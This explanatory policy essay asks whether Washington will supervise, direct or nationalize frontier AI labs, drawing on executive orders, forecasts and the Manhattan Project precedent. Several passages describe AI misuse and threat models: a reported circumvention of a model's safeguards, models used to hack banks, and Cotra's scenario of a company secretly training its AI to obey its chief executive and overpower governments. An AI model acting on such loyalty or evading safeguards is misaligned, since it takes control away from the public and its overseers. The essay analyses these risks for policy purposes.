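# Will the US government take control of frontier AI labs as AGI nears?

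## What counts as oversight, and what counts as state direction?

A handful of American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters and policy researchers have argued for some years that national security worries will lead the federal government to supervise these companies more closely as their systems improve, and perhaps eventually to direct or own what they build. Judging whether that is happening takes some care with terms, because people use "government control" to mean anything from a voluntary safety test to the seizure of a company.

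A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. As of December 2026, the three leading labs are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists executives of all five companies and the head of the chip designer Nvidia as signers of a September 2026 agreement with President Donald Trump. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

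AGI has no agreed test. The definition doesn't specify which intellectual work counts, or whether the machine has to match the average office worker or the specialist. It also doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it beats professors at one task and fails at another that a child could do. Other definitions have the same problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, and reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Neither threshold comes with a measurement. So nobody can pick the date on which AGI arrives and check what the government did next, and a forecast about what happens "as AGI nears" has to rest on narrower capabilities that someone can measure. The government's main review process, under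 Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, likewise depends on a narrower capability, which is how well a model can hack.

Official vocabulary is no guide either, because "super intelligence" in a federal document means ordinary AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department then extended the change to its emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not to legal language.

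### A ladder of government involvement

Most degrees of government involvement fit on a ladder of eight rungs. Several of the precedents below come from *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis. *Soft Nationalization* describes thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. A single ladder is less detailed but easier to remember.

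1. Voluntary testing. A company lets government experts examine its model, and may decline. OpenAI and Anthropic have such an arrangement with the Commerce Department's testing body, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later joined them, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

2. Mandatory reporting. The company must tell the government what it is doing but needs no permission to do it. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models hand over safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

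3. Pre-release review. Officials test a model before the public can use it. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it.

4. Licensing. Nobody may build or release a model without official permission. The United States has no such rule for AI. It does for medicines: a drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

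5. Direction of uses. The government decides what a model may or must do. In early 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over the company's two limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

6. Equity stake. The government holds some of a company's shares. OpenAI has discussed giving it 5%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report of talks and not of a deal.

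7. Ownership. The government takes most or all of a company, the step that people ordinarily mean by nationalization. It took a majority of General Motors in 2009.

8. Centralized project. One government-led program replaces or absorbs the competing private efforts. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual comparison, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted an AI version of it.

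Governments need not take these steps in order. Washington could take shares in a lab without ever licensing a model. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders are interested in the idea.

The ladder also doesn't show whether a company can refuse. The process under Executive Order 14409 has the timing of pre-release review, but it is legally closer to voluntary testing because the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Practice may differ from the text. The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and steady consultation around major launches, whatever the formal rule. A company that depends on the government for contracts, power and export permissions may find it hard to refuse. Outsiders cannot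 easily tell how much of this pressure exists, because it leaves few written records.

### Why ownership and control come apart

Taking an equity stake is a step up the ladder that doesn't necessarily give the government more control. If it holds 5% of a lab and has no special rights, it can lose every shareholder vote. It can also tell a lab whom to serve without owning any shares.

The second situation has already occurred. In mid-2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The government owned no part of Anthropic. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem, and the decision came from an improvised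 process involving cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House. The article concludes that the contest is now over who has the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release, and no longer over ownership. One episode is weak support for such a general claim, but it does show that the government can direct a lab without owning it.

The chipmaker Intel is the opposite case, in which the government took a large stake with very little power to direct the company. The Trump administration acquired roughly a tenth of Intel in August 2025. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

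Whether a government shareholding amounts to oversight or state direction depends on the rights that come with the shares. Cheng and Katzke distinguish a minority holding of perhaps 10% to 25%, which gives the state some influence, from a "golden share", a special class of share that carries a veto over major decisions. A golden share can be a negligible fraction of a company's value and still let its holder block a merger or a sale abroad. Even outright nationalization has taken different forms. According to an article in the IMF's magazine (2026), some nationalizations were forced sales from one private owner to another, in which the state arranged the transfer and kept nothing.

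The government may also control only some uses of AI. In the discussion under their essay, Cheng and Katzke describe a government that firmly controls the uses that touch national security (cyber operations, weapons development, keeping the technology from China) and leaves commercial products mostly alone. They doubt that ownership would add much for such a government, given the legal and political trouble of acquiring it. But ownership would let the government replace managers who might otherwise sue, stall or refuse its directions, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

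### The middle rungs: soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke named the middle of the ladder "soft nationalization". They define it as a wide set of policy levers that a government can use to increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry without taking full ownership. Their examples include government seats on a lab's board, security clearances for key researchers, federal approval of major customers, and a switch that would let an agency shut down a running system. They expect the government to pull such levers one after another as its security concerns grow, and to take companies over only as a last resort. Their essay is a forecast, and they state that they are not recommending any of these measures.

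The Cairo Review divides the same ground more roughly, into three stages. The first is visibility, which the government gets through reports and evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over risky deployments and the release of weights. In the third, the lab's work and the state's work begin to merge through classified development streams, secure facilities for selected models, and government-allocated computing capacity.

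The original use of "soft nationalization" is too broad, since it includes even ordinary government contracts and basic monitoring. Banks file reports and admit inspectors, and nobody thinks of them as nationalized. If every inspection counted, predicting soft nationalization would tell us little, because some inspection of a powerful new industry was always likely. The term is more useful for measures that take away decisions a company would normally make for itself, such as mandatory reviews, licenses, government direction of how its AI is used, and perhaps a government shareholding with a veto. Voluntary testing and simple reporting don't go that far.

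### Who in the government holds the levers

Four federal bodies do most of the work so far.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, decides which sensitive technologies need a license before they go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director now also decides which AI models are "covered frontier models", which fall under the review process of Executive Order 14409. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies' work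 on it.

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed again, as its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, shows. The center also works with companies that don't build frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions, on a subject the government chose, that the center developed with the testing company Scale AI to measure how much a model helps a novice with work that could serve good or bad ends.

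Which agency holds a power can matter as much as how strong the power is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, which makes the final designation, is an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. Its benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies. The testing center may also be moving away from civilian control, out of the Commerce Department and toward the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The same month, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. These arrangements do not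 bring the government closer to directing the labs, but they do put its existing powers in the hands of people whose main job is security.

### Two predictions, not one

People who expect the state to take over AI usually make two predictions. The first is that oversight will increase, with the government seeing more of what the labs do, testing more of their models, and leaving them less room to refuse. The second is that this will end in state-directed models, meaning models whose development, permitted uses or behavior the government decides, whoever owns the company. Evidence of increasing oversight is often presented as evidence of state direction, but it supports that second prediction much less than it seems to.

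The government can oversee an industry closely without directing it. Nuclear power is one of the most closely watched industries in the country, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at privately owned reactors. Cheng and Katzke cite these resident inspectors as a precedent for stationing officials permanently inside AI labs. The inspectors do not decide who buys the electricity or what the buyer does with it. Oversight of AI labs could likewise increase a great deal without producing a state-directed model. A lab might report every large training run, keep federal evaluators in the building and wait a month before each release, and still choose for itself what to build, which customers to serve and which requests its model turns down.

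Oversight can increase without the government providing it. The accord that the six companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls on frontier models, a team inside the company to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. It creates no new regulatory requirement. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

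Growing state involvement could also lead to a halt in frontier AI development rather than state direction of the labs. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, treat a "Light-Touch" world of limited regulation and a "US National Project" as separate scenarios. They have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world would stay stable, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters militarily and economically. Among the other outcomes they describe, they favor an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development over a national project. The halt would require very intrusive monitoring and would leave the government with no new frontier model to direct.

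State direction could also come without a long build-up of oversight. In an emergency, a president could try to give orders to a lab that no official had ever inspected. The Fable 5 restriction was somewhat like this, since officials imposed it before anyone had settled who had the authority to do so. Officials did decide who could use a model, but the restriction was temporary and covered access, not what the model was trained to do. Stronger evidence for the prediction of state direction would be a lasting arrangement in which officials decide a model's purpose, uses or refusals against the wishes of the company that built it.

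## Why would security concerns lead the government to tighten its grip as AGI nears?

People who predict that Washington will tighten its hold on the AI labs mostly rely on six claims:

1. AGI would decide wars, so the first country to have it could dominate the others.
2. Rivals can steal a model, and a company cannot keep out a determined state by itself.
3. Capable models give private users dangerous abilities, such as breaking into banks.
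4. A government will not tolerate a company whose power rivals its own.
5. Rivalry with China leaves no time to wait and see.
6. Only the state has the security clearances, the intelligence and the legal force to respond.

The claims about theft, dangerous users and the state's special powers support closer oversight. They give little reason to expect state direction, because a government can guard a model, or keep criminals away from it, without deciding what the model is used for. Someone who expects state direction also has to believe that AGI would be decisive in war, and that a company that alone had it would be too powerful to leave alone. The claim about China makes the other concerns more urgent, but officials who fear losing a race might either take over the labs or avoid interfering for fear of slowing them down.

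### Four versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect the military to employ AI researchers directly, though he allows that it might. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. He mainly claims that this will happen whether or not it turns out well, but he also argues that it is the least bad option.

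The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members of that advisory body approved, lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI as its first recommendation. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for a "DX" rating, which puts a defense program's orders ahead of all others at its suppliers. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also worked through contracts with companies. The recommendation would not give the government ownership of a lab or a say over how its models behave.

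Kuiken was vice chair by the time of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists from it are narrower. They include security assessments of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) before Americans use them for sensitive purposes, and a requirement that exporters prove that selling advanced chips to China would not leave American buyers short of them.

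*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) starts from security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from lab researchers to former special forces operators, about what a national project would need and how it could fail. They leave open whether the government should own the labs or hire them. They worry more than Aschenbrenner does about the project itself, warning that nobody may be able to control superintelligence and that traditional checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power.

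Cheng and Katzke, who coined the term "soft nationalization", accept most of the same starting points but expect the government to take control gradually. They call a full takeover unlikely, partly because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion when they wrote, and AI research is intertwined with the rest of those companies' business. Policymakers also tend to credit private competition for America's lead. One reader objected that these are obstacles to taking over an ordinary industry, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome them. Cheng and Katzke replied that politicians might need three to five years to become that frightened, and would try milder measures in the meantime. The two sides disagree largely about speed. If AI improves much faster than officials' understanding of it, there may be no time to try milder measures first.

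### Premise 1: AGI would decide wars

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete. He imagines superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and drone swarms stealthy enough to destroy a country's nuclear deterrent in a first strike. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. A former cyber intelligence operator told Harris and Harris that "dual-use" is a nice way to describe what will really be a weapon.

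The evidence is strongest for hacking. The Cairo Review relays reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. That makes the model militarily valuable, but falls far short of making a nuclear arsenal obsolete. A country launching a first strike on a nuclear deterrent would also have to find the submarines, and no one has shown that an AI system could help with that.

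Many people object that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* lists security uses from intelligence analysis to counternarcotics and public health. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap open models through factories, logistics networks and robotics. If AI adds to national power mainly through such varied uses, the country that uses it most widely gains the most, and confining the best models to a military compound would be a mistake.

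Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, which came after the military ones. He also points to Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But the Boeing example supports his opponents' case at least as well, because the company stayed private throughout, and the government restricted who could buy its bombers without running its airliner business.

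A forecast depends more on whether officials come to believe AGI would be decisive than on whether it really would be. Even if they do, Washington usually gets weapons by buying them from private companies and forbidding their sale to others. AGI's military importance therefore supports only the partial control that Cheng and Katzke describe, over uses that affect national security, unless those uses can't be separated from civilian ones. They may be inseparable in a general-purpose model, since the same weights can serve both.

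### Premise 2: Rivals can steal the models, and companies cannot stop them alone

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says thieves could also target algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training work better. He estimates that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger. He wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, and that the labs did almost no background checks.

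The think tank RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* that year, with a scale of security levels based on how capable a thief a company could stop. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes the top level, SL5, as a very long way from what companies had. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at level two or three and estimated that reaching level five could take five years of research and development. Those estimates are dated, and the labs may have improved since. RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, which are far harder to contain than weights because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

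How much rivals have already stolen is uncertain. Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Much of their evidence is testimony from unnamed insiders, including a researcher who described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The public cases they cite are smaller, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Their conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

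The best-documented copying of American models uses their outputs and requires no break-in. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs and reproduce the models' abilities. Moving the weights to a more secure facility would not stop this as long as anyone can buy access to the model, but checking who the customers are might.

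Aschenbrenner's own chapter offers some support for rules and contracts over a takeover. He writes that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, similarly guessed that the company's leaders know about the spying but expect at most a light penalty for bad security and fear losing the race if they fix it. This is the usual argument for a rule that binds all competitors equally. A government can write and enforce such a rule without owning the labs, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* likewise recommends a public-private partnership.

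Aschenbrenner replies that rules would stop ordinary spies but not a state that made stealing the weights its top priority. He cites an estimate from one unnamed security expert, who told him that China would probably still get the weights despite an all-out private effort, and that only something close to a government project could cut the chance below 10%. But the government has had serious breaches too, and Aschenbrenner's list of successful foreign espionage includes the theft of 22 million of its security-clearance files.

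How strict the security is also affects how much control the government gains. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares the task to Los Alamos, a town left off maps, where atomic scientists lived behind fences with cover stories. Aschenbrenner wants data centers cut off from outside networks, including the machines that serve users as well as those that train models. A model that ran only in such data centers could not answer the public over the internet. Security this extreme would largely determine who a company's customers could be, which is a form of state direction, whereas moderate security leaves that choice to the company.

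Strict vetting would have another drawback. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, so a rule that excluded them would weaken the labs it was meant to protect. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports the same tension at a House hearing in June 2026, where some witnesses described decades of Chinese technology theft and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

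### Premise 3: Capable models give private users dangerous abilities

Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence that some models are too dangerous for general release when it withheld Mythos because of what the model could do for hackers. It gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic conceded that somebody has to hold certain models back, but in principle that could be a company, an insurer or an independent auditor. The Cairo Review reads too much into the decision when it holds that a lab which does this has conceded the central premise behind state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

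Attackers are already using AI to do harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Also in September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing time can remove the safeguards on Zhipu's model.

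These cases support the security concerns but weaken the argument for tighter control of American labs. A review of American models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and a few months may be enough to fix the most important software. But controlling OpenAI, however tightly, would not let Washington recall weights that a Chinese company has already released. The Cairo Review adds that each increase in government leverage over American labs makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear losing access.

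Concern about dangerous users most naturally leads to testing models before release and checking who gets the strongest versions. A ban on helping with biological weapons would go slightly further, since the government would be telling a company what its model must refuse. That would be state direction in a narrow sense, but the company would still control everything else the model does.

### Premise 4: A government will not tolerate a company that rivals its own power

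Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how one AI company's small lead over its rivals could become enormous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. That could change once AI does most of the work of improving AI. If, for illustration, this made research ten times faster, a rival three months behind would be missing thirty months of progress at the old pace.

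Police, auditors and the armed forces might then have only the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra writes that if the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Aschenbrenner has a similar worry about military power. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

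This is the strongest reason for state direction because it concerns who gives the orders, which guards at the data center and inspectors in the office do not change. Yet Cotra is interested in two rules, both verified by a third party, and does not ask for state ownership. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that none could keep the best one to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to be loyal to someone or something else. The second rule would itself be a limited form of state direction, since the law would determine whom the model obeys. A commenter on the essay thought partial or full nationalization was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling what frontier models aim for, and found that prospect worrying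 as well.

The premise depends on fast progress and on one company getting well ahead of the rest. If several labs stay close, a government can turn to the others when one defies it. But Cotra notes that a close race leaves less time to make the systems safe. A government that will not tolerate one company's lead may also be unable to prevent it. Officials would have to act before the lead appeared, when the danger still looked speculative. If they waited for proof, the company might already be too strong for them.

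### Premise 5: Rivalry with China rules out waiting

Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China is further ahead than anyone thought. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that reaching AGI first would give Beijing a "strategic monopoly on global power". Cheng and Katzke conclude more narrowly that Washington will not slow frontier development without an international agreement that includes China.

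The US lead over China in AI has shrunk since these arguments first appeared. In 2024, Cheng and Katzke cited an estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind. By November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee was reporting that the US no longer had even a six-month lead in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. A shorter lead makes officials more anxious, but it also means a secret national project would have less of an advantage to protect.

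Critics answer that people who want to win the AI race are partly creating it. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitization theory, which studies how leaders win acceptance for extraordinary measures by presenting an issue as a security threat. It faults Aschenbrenner for neglecting the option of a pause in AI development and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. An article in the Cairo Review describes how the race could escalate. American officials and labs say that AI could enable catastrophic attacks and that China must not have it. The Chinese government concludes that American labs belong to a national security project and responds in kind, which gives each government more reason to pull its labs closer. As an alternative, the article mentions a suggestion by Chris Lehane of OpenAI that the United States use its lead to build a global governance body, possibly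 including China.

China has its own AI ambitions, independent of American rhetoric. The House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. The evidence for a Chinese crash program to reach AGI is weaker. Harris and Harris point to infrastructure investments equivalent to about $250 billion, which they say "could be viewed" as a first step toward such a program. The Cairo Review describes a government that steers private companies through filing rules, purchasing and the allocation of computing power, and that fears ruining them by taking them over.

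The spiral is a serious argument against Washington taking control, but it gives less reason to doubt that Washington will, because a race would push American officials toward control even if American policy had helped start it.

The larger weakness is that the premise doesn't establish which kind of policy wins a race. Technology companies, as Sitaraman and Pascal describe, use it to argue that America must rely on its leading firms to beat China, so anything that restrains them helps China. Sitaraman and Pascal reject that reasoning and want publicly owned computing and models alongside the private ones, as well as utility-style regulation. The Commission used the same premise to ask for contracts. Fear of China is a reason for a takeover only if one already believes that the private labs leak too much or cannot move fast enough.

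### Premise 6: Only the state has the means to respond

Governments have some powers that no company can match. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner names the authority to vet employees intensively, the threat of prison for people who leak secrets, and the NSA's knowledge of how other states attack.

The government's intelligence advantage is less clear. Harris and Harris observe that China spies on American companies while American agencies do not, so Beijing may at times have known more about OpenAI's progress than Washington did. One former researcher told them that staff were not allowed to talk to the government. The labs have since signed testing agreements, which should have reduced this ignorance. Requiring the labs to report to the government would address any remaining gaps more directly than taking ownership of them.

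The government can also lend its security powers to companies that stay private. Defense contractors have shareholders, but their employees hold security clearances and work in secure rooms. The Cairo Review expects the frontier labs to end up in a similar position, with private owners, cleared staff, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It names four events that could lead Washington to take more control: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

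All of this assumes that officials notice in time. Aschenbrenner expects them to be late and clumsy, as they were with Covid and the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get only $6,000 for his early fission research, and in 1941 an American committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner treats lateness as something that would only delay the government's project, but it could prevent the project altogether if by then one company has the kind of lead that Cotra describes or a rival has already stolen the weights.

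*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, October 2026) described a Congress that was still unprepared and far from agreeing with the president on the government's role, even though AI executives were asking for regulation. The executive branch has acted faster, but bluntly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June, apparently in the same episode as the Fable 5 restriction. Officials who understand a danger late may therefore skip the gradual steps that Cheng and Katzke expect and go straight from leaving a model alone to shutting it down.

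## How did the US take control of atomic energy, and how much did it give back?

People who predict a government takeover of AI usually point to the Manhattan Project, but the government's role in atomic energy began before that project and changed after it. In early 1940 the federal government had just begun to fund uranium research. By August 1946 it owned every American plant that could make bomb material in quantity and all of the material itself, and it had the legal power to restrict what anyone published about it. Over the next eighteen years it let private companies into the nuclear power business but kept the weapons and the secrecy law.

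### Physicists kept the first secrets

In late 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split, a process physicists named fission. If each split also released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea with him.

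Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) shows how close Szilard came to succeeding anyway. By March 1939 the Columbia group knew that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its papers. Leading British physicists promised their support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The French disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and believed, partly because of a mistaken American news release, that the main result was already out. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany took the news to their governments, which began supporting their own research.

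The American government preferred to leave the censorship of fission research to physicists. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the federal uranium committee suggested that they censor themselves as they saw fit. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at a scientific meeting that same month. By the summer, journal editors had agreed to send him papers on fission, and his committee decided which ones to hold back. The German army was overrunning France by then. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

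The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor if it was pure enough. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. But the system also leaked in June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium because they had not seen its connection to bombs.

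Szilard's first attempt at a secrecy pact failed because one capable group did not join. A secrecy pact among American AI labs would have the same problem with any Chinese developer that publishes its models.

### The Army takes over and hires companies

Private foundations funded most atomic research in 1939 and 1940, in university laboratories, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Energy Department history. The government's share of the funding grew after June 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt approved a new research committee under the science administrator Vannevar Bush. Gosling credits Bush with blocking further articles on uranium, whereas Weart credits Breit's committee and sees no government involvement.

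In July 1941 a British report laid out specific plans for a bomb and convinced Vannevar Bush that one could be built in time to use in the war. Once the task became building factories, he brought in the Army Corps of Engineers, which knew construction and could keep the work secret. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, and Roosevelt approved full-scale plants that December. Gosling finds that no single decision created the project, and that each commitment followed from earlier ones over about three years. This is closer to the gradual tightening of control that Cheng and Katzke expect for AI than to a sudden seizure.

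The Army took over the program without taking over any companies. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster built and Tennessee Eastman ran a plant to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history page, DuPont gave the government all patents and took a fee of one dollar above its costs, because critics had called it a war profiteer after the First World War. In return, the government covered any losses and gave DuPont complete control of the plutonium work. The Chicago scientists who had invented the process complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary.

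The government owned the factories but still depended on a private company's willingness to run them. DuPont withdrew from Hanford in 1946, although the Secretary of War pleaded with it to stay. It returned to the field in 1950 only after asking for full responsibility for a new set of reactors and a letter from President Harry Truman on their importance to national security.

Gosling puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war and its peak workforce at about 130,000, comparable to the American car industry. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* uses a lower total from another official history, $1.89 billion through 1945, and breaks it down by site. Whoever controlled the bomb material controlled the weapon, and making that material took 84% of the money, with 63% going to Oak Ridge and 21% to Hanford. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where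 scientists designed the bombs, took 4%.

### The monopoly of 1946

After the war, Congress first considered a bill that gave the military a strong role in running atomic energy and threatened ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking its security rules. Many of the project's scientists objected that they had accepted such control only because of the war. Wellerstein, in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes their campaign as one of the first major attempts by American scientists to organize and lobby for a political goal. They succeeded in getting Congress to pass a different bill, which put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. Groves opposed the new bill because he thought it had weak security provisions and too few soldiers.

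The civilian law was still one of the most sweeping that Congress has written for a technology. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, only the Commission could own facilities for producing fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. The one exception was for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers lawfully made, though it had to pay compensation. People needed a license to move uranium ore once it was mined. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

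The Act's most unusual provision made information about atomic energy secret by default, whereas a document ordinarily becomes secret when an official decides that it should. This "restricted data" included everything about how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce fissionable material and how to generate power from it, unless the Commission decided that people could publish it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because a physicist's bomb design is secret as soon as she thinks of it, even if she works alone. The penalty for passing restricted data to someone with intent to injure the United States could be death.

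Scientists had become cautious even before the Act. APS News (2024) recounts how John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, tried after the war to print the papers on the discovery of plutonium that he had held back. The physicist Edward Condon agreed that further delay would do "actual harm" to research, but he wanted to check in every possible way before publishing because of what he called "spy scare hysteria". He sent Tate to the man who had just stepped down as head of the project's declassification committee.

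### What the government gave back

The 1946 Act left no room for a commercial nuclear industry. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it created "a virtual Government monopoly", and Cold War calculations led officials first to restrict commercial uses and then, by 1954, to reverse course. Like rivalry with the Soviet Union then, competition with China could push Washington either to take control of AI or to leave it to companies.

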